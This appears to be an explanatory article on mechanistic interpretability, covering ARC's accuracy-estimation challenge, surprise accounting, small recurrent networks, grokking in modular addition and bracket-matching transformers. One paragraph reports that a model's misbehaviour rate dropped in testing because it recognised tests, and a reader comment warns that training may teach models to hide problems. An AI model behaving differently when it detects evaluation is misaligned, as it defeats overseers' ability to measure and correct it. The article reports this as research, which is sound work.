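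The potential advantage is greatest for rare events. Suppose a network fails only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding one failure by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each condition's probability with about a million runs and multiply the three estimates.

The obvious way to cheat is to write the network's accuracy into the explanation. To prevent this, ARC asks for the average output in each of many randomly chosen contexts, too many for a short explanation to list. An estimate can also be close by luck, so ARC tests the estimation method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights.

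Michael Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that the group still has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC wants explanations for an algorithm to use, rather than a person, so an explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network. A network could meet ARC's standard without anyone understanding it in the ordinary sense.

The method already works on some networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a known distribution of inputs changes at each layer. The calculation tracks each neuron's average, how pairs of neurons vary together and, given enough compute, more complex relationships. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of compute budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations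 of random products* reports methods competitive with sampling for several other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logic formulas.

Training creates structure that random weights lack. ARC's larger trained networks have at most 1,408 parameters, but ARC would still regard matching sampling on most of them as a major breakthrough. Text adds another problem, because nobody can write down the distribution that Wikipedia articles come from. Winer thinks it is acceptable to learn about the data from samples as long as the analysis of the network stays mechanistic, but ARC has done little concrete work on this.

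### Surprise accounting

Only one of the five standards comes with a definition of "full". Surprise accounting measures, in bits, how surprising a network's behaviour remains once someone has explained it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An explanation of a network can be scored by adding two amounts. The first grows whenever the explanation relies on something that could easily have been otherwise, such as a weight happening to be positive. The second grows with the amount of behaviour the explanation leaves to chance. Compression contests use a similar total, the size of the program plus the size of the compressed file, so a bigger program improves the score only if it shrinks the file by more than the program grew.

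ARC demonstrates the method on a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit is made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each of those outputs is a coin toss that came up TRUE, for a total of 256 bits. The total then falls as someone points out more of the structure:

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
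|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing it adds one bit to the explanation and saves about 150. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates saves barely more bits than it adds until we also notice that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, which means one of the two is always TRUE.

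For a trained network, ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the bits of optimisation that selected the network. If only one in 1,024 random settings of the weights would do as well, finding it took 10 bits. An explanation is complete when its total surprise is no larger than the bits of optimisation. By this measure, a lookup table can fully explain memorised facts if no shorter account exists.

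Nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation went into a network. The size of the weights gives only an upper limit, about 8.7 million bits for Bellard's small LSTM at 16 bits per weight. An explanation could be shorter than that and still be much longer than it needs to be. The number of bits counted for each observation also depends on what one assumes was possible beforehand. Counting the OR gate as one bit assumes that AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. Nobody has found a principled way to choose such assumptions, and a convenient choice can make an explanation look shorter than it is.

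### Whether to aim for full understanding

Some researchers doubt that standards like these are worth pursuing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues explain why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

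The best evidence for the view that partial understanding can be enough comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Without needing to know how the rest of the model worked, researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%.

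Nanda and colleagues are also wary of toy networks and very small language models, because findings in them may be quirks that don't carry over to large models. They don't rule out such projects, but expect a stronger case for their relevance. A study of a small enwik8 network would have to make that case.

In an essay published the same month, Gao argues for continuing. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program instead of guessing from a few printed messages. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from today's. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Small networks are useful because their mechanisms may recur in larger ones, and because researchers can improve their tools on them. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of, which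 Gao takes as a sign that the field has plenty of room for measurable progress.

A reader's reply to the essay questions whether the goal is possible, because large models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. A person who looked up only the relevant details would still need to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. ARC deals with this difficulty by giving up on human understanding and having an algorithm read the explanation.

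Another reader defends Gao by pointing to a limit of the pragmatic approach. If developers find a warning sign in a model's activations and train the model until the sign disappears, they may only have taught it to hide the problem. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals and need fewer resources, so the research that survives is whatever scores best on the metric, even if it explains little. Nanda and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that a measurable task can itself test understanding, for example by giving a model a hidden goal and seeing whether other researchers can find it.

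The two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda and colleagues want some researchers to keep doing open-ended basic science, but think too many already prefer it, especially if very capable AI could arrive soon. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks it is worth trying for despite that risk.

ARC released its AlgZoo networks in January 2026 partly in response to this debate. It shares the ambitious camp's goal but criticises the camp's choice of models, saying that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do these tiny networks' tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain the large models completely should be able to explain the tiny ones. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not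 "interpretability".

Neither camp had prevailed by November 2026, when *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) listed the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six directions in the field. ARC has meanwhile lowered its immediate target to matching sampling, which it generally considers easier than full understanding by surprise accounting. Even this requires a way to find the structure that training creates and use it to improve an estimate. Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

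## Explaining networks of 10 to 432 parameters

ARC more or less fully understands an AlgZoo network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432, despite substantial effort. AlgZoo contains four families of small recurrent networks and transformers, one per task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

These networks read one number at a time and update a hidden state h, which has one value per neuron:

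hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ), starting from h₀ = 0

scores = V hₙ

ReLU turns negative values into zero. After the last number, V converts the state into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. With k neurons and lists of n numbers, U holds k weights, W holds k² and V holds n × k. A network with two neurons and lists of two numbers therefore has 10 parameters, one with four neurons and three numbers has 32, and one with sixteen neurons and ten numbers has 432. The inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half are negative. ARC wants to explain each network's accuracy.

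### Ten parameters, six cases

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The 10-parameter network picks the wrong position about once in 13,000 tries.

ARC begins by rescaling the neurons. Doubling the input to a ReLU neuron doubles its output, so a researcher can double all the weights that feed a neuron and halve all the weights that carry its output elsewhere without changing the network's answers. ARC picks scales that turn both weights in U into +1 or −1. If we call the neurons A and B, the result is:

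- U is +1 for A and −1 for B.
- W has the rows (−a, b) and (c, −d), where a and d are between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1.
- In V, A raises the score of the first position and lowers that of the second, and B does the opposite.

After the first number, A holds x₁ if it is positive and B holds its size if it is negative. The other neuron is at zero. Working through the second step gives:

- If x₁ is positive, A = ReLU(x₂ − a x₁) and B = ReLU(c x₁ − x₂).
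- If x₁ is negative, A = ReLU(x₂ − b x₁) and B = ReLU(d x₁ − x₂).

So A roughly measures how far the second number exceeds the first, and B measures the reverse. Two neurons could be on or off in eight combinations over the two steps, but only six can occur. In each of them the scores are a linear function of the inputs, so there are six cases to check:

| First number | Second number | Active neurons | Answer |
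|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below a x₁ | B | Second position, always right |
| Positive | Between a x₁ and c x₁ | A and B | Almost always right |
| Positive | Above c x₁ | A | First position, always right |
| Negative | Below b x₁ | B | Second position, always right |
| Negative | Between b x₁ and d x₁ | A and B | Almost always right |
| Negative | Above d x₁ | A | First position, always right |

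In the first row, for example, a is at most 1, so a number below a x₁ must also be below x₁. The second number is then the smaller one, and B correctly favours the second position. The other three rows with a single active neuron work the same way.

All the errors come from the two rows where both neurons are active. In those rows, the second score minus the first equals p x₁ − q x₂, where p and q are positive numbers that depend on the weights. The network would always be right if p and q were equal. Training brought them to within about one part in 2,048 of each other, so if x₁ is 1, the network is wrong only when x₂ is in an interval about 0.0005 wide next to 1.

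The error rate can be calculated by treating each pair of inputs as a point on a plane. All directions from the origin are equally likely, because the inputs are independent draws from the same bell curve. The correct boundary is the line x₁ = x₂, and the network's boundary is tilted away from it by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. The network gets the answer wrong in the two slivers between these boundaries, which together take up about 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, or one part in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

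ARC also counts how surprising each part of the explanation is, in bits. Rescaling adds none, because it would work whatever the weights were. The signs of the ten weights add 10 bits, and checking whether each entry of W is larger or smaller than 1 adds another 4. Comparing the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ in the four cases with one active neuron adds 4 more. Each of the two near-equalities between p and q adds 11 bits, because a match to one part in 2,048 has a probability of about 2⁻¹¹ by chance. The total is about 40 bits, and almost nothing remains unexplained.

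The 4 bits for comparing coefficients look redundant, since those comparisons follow from the sizes of the entries of W. 4 bits hardly matter, though, because the number of bits of optimisation is itself a rough guess. ARC considers 40 bits of optimisation plausible, since training probably had to make p and q nearly equal to get such a low error rate. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands the network.

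The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand, by setting a, b, c and d to 1:

U = (+1, −1)

W = rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1)

V = rows (+1, −1) and (−1, +1)

With inputs −0.7 and 0.4, A is ReLU(−0.7) = 0 and B is ReLU(0.7) = 0.7 after the first number. After the second, A is ReLU(−0 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 1.1 and B is ReLU(0 − 0.7 − 0.4) = 0. The scores are 1.1 for the first position and −1.1 for the second, so the network correctly picks −0.7 as the smaller number. For any pair of inputs, the two scores are x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂.

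### Using symmetry at 32 parameters

Checking every case soon becomes impractical. The 32-parameter network has up to 512 combinations of on and off neurons, and the 432-parameter network has up to 2¹⁴⁵, a 44-digit number. Many of these can't occur, but the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of steps. An explanation that listed them all would soon contain more bits of surprise than the weights, and would take far longer to compute than an estimate from sampling.

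The 32-parameter network picks the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC considers even this network too deep for a pure case-by-case check to count as an explanation, so it looks for approximate symmetries that make some cases copies of others.

In the hand-built network for two numbers, a symmetry halves the number of cases to check. Flipping the signs of both inputs has the same effect as swapping A and B, and it flips the signs of the scores. Checking the three cases with a positive first number therefore covers the other three. In a trained network, the matching weights are only roughly equal, so the shortcut still saves work but introduces some error.

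ARC estimated the 32-parameter network's accuracy in two ways, which rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. In tests on noisy copies of the network, the method roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, but is less sure of this than it is for the 10-parameter network. The analysis again led to a better network built by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

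### Running maxima at 432 parameters

The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC looked for neurons that depend on only a few others, and found a pair, numbered 2 and 4, that receive almost nothing from the rest of the hidden state. After rescaling, their weights are close to +1, −1 or 0, and their updates are approximately:

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

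new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Here x is the newest number, and the neuron values on the right are from the previous step. The sum of the two neurons is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number so far has been negative. If this sum is M, the next step sets neuron 2 to M and neuron 4 to ReLU(x − M), which is the amount by which x exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't. The new sum is therefore the larger of x and M. Both neurons start at zero, so the sum is the running maximum at every step.

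Three more neurons build on this pair:

new neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)

new neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − x)

new neuron 1 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − x)

The rule ReLU(m − x) = max(m, x) − x makes these easier to read. Neuron 7 is the maximum of all the numbers so far, minus the newest one. Neuron 6 uses only neuron 2, which is one step behind, so its value is the maximum of all the numbers so far except the one just before the newest, minus the newest.

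Let y be the number just before x. Before the update, neurons 2 and 4 add up to M, neuron 7 holds M − y, and neuron 6 holds L − y, where L is the maximum excluding the number before y. The sum inside neuron 1's ReLU is then M + (L − y) − (M − y) − x, which simplifies to L − x. Neuron 1 therefore gives the maximum excluding the third-newest number, minus the newest number.

With the idealised weights, the first four numbers of a list might produce these values:

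| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Adding the newest number, 0.2, back to the last three entries of the bottom row gives 1.1, 1.1 and 0.7. A leave-one-out maximum is lower than the overall maximum only when the number left out is the largest. Neuron 6 leaves out 0.7, so its maximum is unchanged. Neuron 1 leaves out 1.1, the largest number, so it gives the second-largest. Because the network's maximums cannot go below 0, these features also fail when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, which happens about 1.1% of the time.

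ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network with 22 neurons, which computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. The trained network has 16 neurons, so it cannot be using this exact design.

The five neurons above have unusually few strong connections. Most of the other 11 have many more, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built version. The five formulas are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the errors build up. This matters more for neurons with longer formulas. In neuron 1, for instance, M cancels out only if several weights are exactly +1 or −1.

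Because of these gaps, ARC cannot use its partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. Before any analysis, the natural guess would be 10%, since there are ten positions. ARC expects that doing as well as sampling will require a mostly automatic method that combines features like these with the case-checking and symmetries it used on the smaller networks.

### The challenge and its first takers

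ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate of the 432-parameter network's accuracy that matches sampling. A quick way to test a method is to try it on noisy copies of the network, as long as the noise changes the accuracy significantly. A better test, which takes more compute, is to train many networks from different random starting points and try the method on those. ARC supplies five more networks of the same design and says a good method should work on them too.

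Two readers took up the problem in the comments when ARC cross-posted AlgZoo to LessWrong, a discussion site. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a simple formula for the signal that each receives from the hidden state:

signal ≈ α × M + β × max(S, 0)

M is the largest number so far and S is the second-largest. The values of α and β depend on the neuron and on how long ago M arrived. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these signals, though only about 95% for some subsets of the data.

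This agrees with ARC's derivation. Neuron 6's signal should be S if the neuron leaves out the largest number, and M otherwise. The reader had extended the pattern to neuron 8 by fitting activations, but could only partly explain how the weights produce them. The reader had not examined ten of the other neurons and could not say how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

Martin Keane tried to explain how the network stores that position. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes must come from interference by the smaller inputs. Removing almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy, which suggests that the 11 densely connected neurons are also necessary.

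In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral after a large number arrives. Its angle at the end of the list shows how long ago the number arrived, and the output weights convert this angle into a position. A second signal, about a quarter as strong, helps determine whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Without it, the network could easily confuse the two positions.

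Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane noticed that the set of active neurons stays quite stable after a large number arrives. If that set is fixed, every later step is linear, so a single matrix can replace them all. Each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy has its own matrix, which makes 90 matrices.

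The matrices were fairly simple. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87–93% when it comes second. Keane posted code for this analysis but was unsure whether it met the request.

An account based only on the two largest numbers leaves out what causes the errors, so it would predict 100% accuracy, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. Sampling typically gets that close in about 20 runs. A successful estimate would have to calculate how often the eight smaller numbers make the network answer incorrectly.

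By early December 2026, nobody had published a method that meets ARC's challenge.

### Better estimates for random networks

ARC's own published successes are with networks whose weights are random. Wu and colleagues track statistics called cumulants from layer to layer in random MLPs. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants measure variation, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

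The researchers proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, their best algorithm needs *n* times less computation than sampling, where *n* is the number of neurons per layer, once the layers are wide enough and the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. It beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by much less with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. In theory, it would outperform sampling again if the layers were wider.

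The results are most striking for rare events. The researchers had a network output 1 when a final value exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often it would output 1. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, the algorithm had a typical error under 30% even when the probability of a 1 was about 1 in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always have produced no 1s.

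The 432-parameter network is a poor fit for this method for two reasons. It has only 16 neurons, and matching sampling on narrow random networks to arbitrarily high accuracy is still an open problem. It also uses the same weights at each of its ten steps. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs because repeating the same weights makes complicated structure far more likely to arise by chance. Solving random recurrent networks might be major progress towards a method that works for every network.

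Trained networks are harder to handle. The algorithm works because low-order cumulants capture most of what matters in a wide random network, but certain higher-order ones can matter much more in a trained network, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The number of possible cumulants grows so quickly with their order that an algorithm cannot track them all. ARC hopes to specify which ones the algorithm should track and to update that selection after each step of training. It compares this plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case and the updates as the inductive step.

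Work on trained weights is at an early stage. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer in which only the weights after that layer are trained. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16, repeatedly adjusting its weights to lower the estimated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the weights become less random.

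ARC also runs an open contest on random networks with the competition site AIcrowd. In the first phase, entrants estimated the average outputs of random MLPs with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The second phase, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed to entries on 17 October 2026. Each phase's computing budget was enough to run a network about 65,000 times. Outperforming sampling is harder at these depths than in the shallow networks where ARC's algorithm did best. But the contest networks are untrained, so even a winning method might not work on the trained 432-parameter network.

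## Recovering the algorithm of a network trained on arithmetic or brackets

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the best-known explanations of a toy network. The network is a transformer with over 200,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the AlgZoo network that ARC has not yet fully explained. Its algorithm can still be written in three lines of trigonometry. The explanation passed demanding tests, but other researchers have since revised parts of it several times.

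### Adding by rotation

The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs their sum modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113), so 100 and 20 give 7. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but it did badly on unseen pairs until it had been through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on those pairs then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

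The trained network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number *a* sits at the angle w*a*, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers go around the circle before returning to the start. The network stores each number as the coordinates cos(w*a*) and sin(w*a*), then combines the coordinates of *a* and *b*:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

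sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score each possible answer *c*, it uses a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the correct answer. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, with k = 1, so that each step is 72°. The number 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The first two identities give −0.809 and 0.588, the coordinates of the point at 144°. The scores are then:

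| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score belongs to 2, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

With 113 possible answers, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the highest-scoring wrong answers, which score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at others. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

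### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores lie almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the matching wave in *a* + *b* accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the computation. Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73 nats.

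| Change | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

These results are strong evidence that the network relies on the five frequencies. But some of the changes improved the loss, so the simplified version does not match the network exactly. The formulas also leave out 79 of the 512 neurons, and the predicted waves account for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

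The researchers also used the explanation to see what happened during the long delay before grokking, by calculating the loss in two new ways throughout training. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the scores, so it measures how well the rotation algorithm works. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and uses only training pairs, so it measures how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

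The network memorised its training examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was gradually switching to the rotation algorithm on pairs it already answered correctly. Test loss dropped suddenly only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks weights, probably drove this change, because the rotation algorithm works with smaller weights than memorisation does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint.

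Later work supports the idea that memorising and generalising circuits compete. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which researchers used this idea to predict two new effects and then observed both. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on too little data. In "semi-grokking", the delayed improvement stops short of full accuracy.

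Researchers can calculate restricted and excluded loss only after training, because they need to know which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would grok.

### Clocks and pizzas

The rotation algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this ability by fixing all the attention weights at 1, so that the network could only add the vectors for the two numbers before passing them to the MLP. The network still learned to add modulo 59.

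They named the rotation algorithm the "clock" and called the alternative they found the "pizza". A pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8 o'clock, on the opposite side. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, so the network has to treat opposite directions as the same answer. Absolute values make this possible, and two ReLU neurons can compute one. The network can then use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t to double the angle and recover *a* + *b*. The resulting score is:

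|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Because of the extra factor, a pizza network cannot use a single circle to add two numbers on opposite sides of it. Their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. On a clock face, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different sums. The network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left their network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

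The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores on each of its three main circles, against about 75% for the clock formula. A second measure tracks how far the correct answer's score depends on the gap between the two numbers, from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). Its value was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. Across many training runs with gradually stronger attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizzas to clocks.

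Most of the networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs arranged the numbers in clear circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### What the neurons compute

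ReLU neurons don't multiply their inputs, so both algorithms still needed an explanation of how the MLP produces waves in *a* + *b*. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied each neuron's value before the ReLU. In the first layer of both clock and pizza networks, this value is approximately one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, with no product of the two. Nanda and colleagues had fitted the neurons' outputs, which do contain products, and had also found products in two of the attention heads.

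*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that such neurons are enough. Each neuron receives cos(w*a* + φ₁) + cos(w*b* + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are random shifts, applies ReLU, and adds the result to the score of *c* with weight cos(w*c* + φ₁ + φ₂). Across many neurons, the random shifts cancel everything except a wave in *a* + *b* − *c*. The probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

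In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged the division into clocks and pizzas. They trained hundreds of networks and also examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, a clock and a pizza. For each of these two, they plotted the combined inputs of all the neurons that share a frequency, and both plots showed the same disc of midpoints. They concluded that true clocks are possible in theory but do not arise naturally. However, the shared first-layer pattern does not by itself explain why the two networks' scores depended so differently on the gap between the numbers.

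McCracken and colleagues propose a more general description that covers both algorithms. Dividing a whole number below 91 by 7 and by 13 gives two remainders that together identify it. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10, respectively. In the researchers' account, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to an approximate set, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. This describes the strategy the networks share but leaves out the details that distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm.

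Modular addition has been studied heavily, but two questions remain open. An MLP with one hidden layer and fixed codes for the input numbers learns every possible frequency, which is 29 for addition modulo 59. An MLP that can learn its own codes uses only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, and they think a full understanding of the task requires knowing this.

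### When two explanations pass the same tests

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one algorithm for all finite groups, in which the network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm is the one Nanda and colleagues had found.

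The main test was a network with 128 neurons that combines rearrangements of five objects. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its scores, and using only this part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the product matrices of the more important family from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The researchers found similar evidence in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, although which matrices a network used varied with its random starting point.

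*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a different explanation for networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized sets that divide up a group. For example, the rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5 form a coset with 24 members. If one rearrangement moves object 1 to place 3 and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, their combination belongs to that coset. A few such facts are enough to determine the answer without matrix multiplication.

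The earlier tests could not easily rule this out. A function that marks whether object 1 ends up in place 5 is a constant plus a combination of entries from the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues were looking for. A network that uses cosets can therefore contain those entries, and removing them would ruin its performance too. The ablations showed which information the network needs, but not how the network combines it.

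McCracken and colleagues suggest that approximate cosets may explain networks trained on any group. They tested modular addition themselves and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for permutations, so many other groups remain untested.

### Bracket matching without the textbook method

The textbook method for matching brackets uses a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. A program adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it when the matching bracket arrives. In "([]{", the last bracket still open is "{", so the only valid closing bracket is "}". A transformer could do the same with an attention head that attends to the last bracket still open.

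In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on strings with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All the networks predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns varied widely. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns on one string was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns.

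They also proved that a transformer can solve the task while attending equally to every position. Suppose the first layer gives each opening bracket a vector for its type and depth, and gives the matching closing bracket the opposite vector. Each completed pair then cancels out in the average, leaving only the unclosed brackets, and the MLP can pick out the deepest one. In experiments, networks with this uniform attention exceeded 99% accuracy, even though their attention patterns contain no information about which brackets match.

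Looking at a single weight matrix can be equally misleading. Wen and colleagues proved that setting some weights of a large random transformer to zero can make it approximate either of two smaller networks that do different things, while any one chosen matrix stays the same in both pruned versions.

### Information a network contains but may not use

Researchers often look for information inside a network with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some property from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tested this in two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. The main task used 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The networks chose the correct closing bracket in at least 98.2% of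 cases where the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

The researchers looked for three kinds of information: the number of open brackets (depth), the distance between two brackets in the nested structure, and the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Probes recovered depth and distance only roughly, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35. The most recent open bracket could be read from the second layer's attention, which gave it at least 98% of the weight.

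They then removed each kind of information and, for comparison, a random part of the network of the same size:

| What they removed | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Change after random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions that encode distance | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| Eight directions that encode distance | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| 32 directions that encode distance | −45.8 | −75.1 |
| Attention to the last open bracket | −96.7 | −1.4 |

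The attention figures come from harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types of bracket and 18 levels. On those versions, removing the depth information had no effect.

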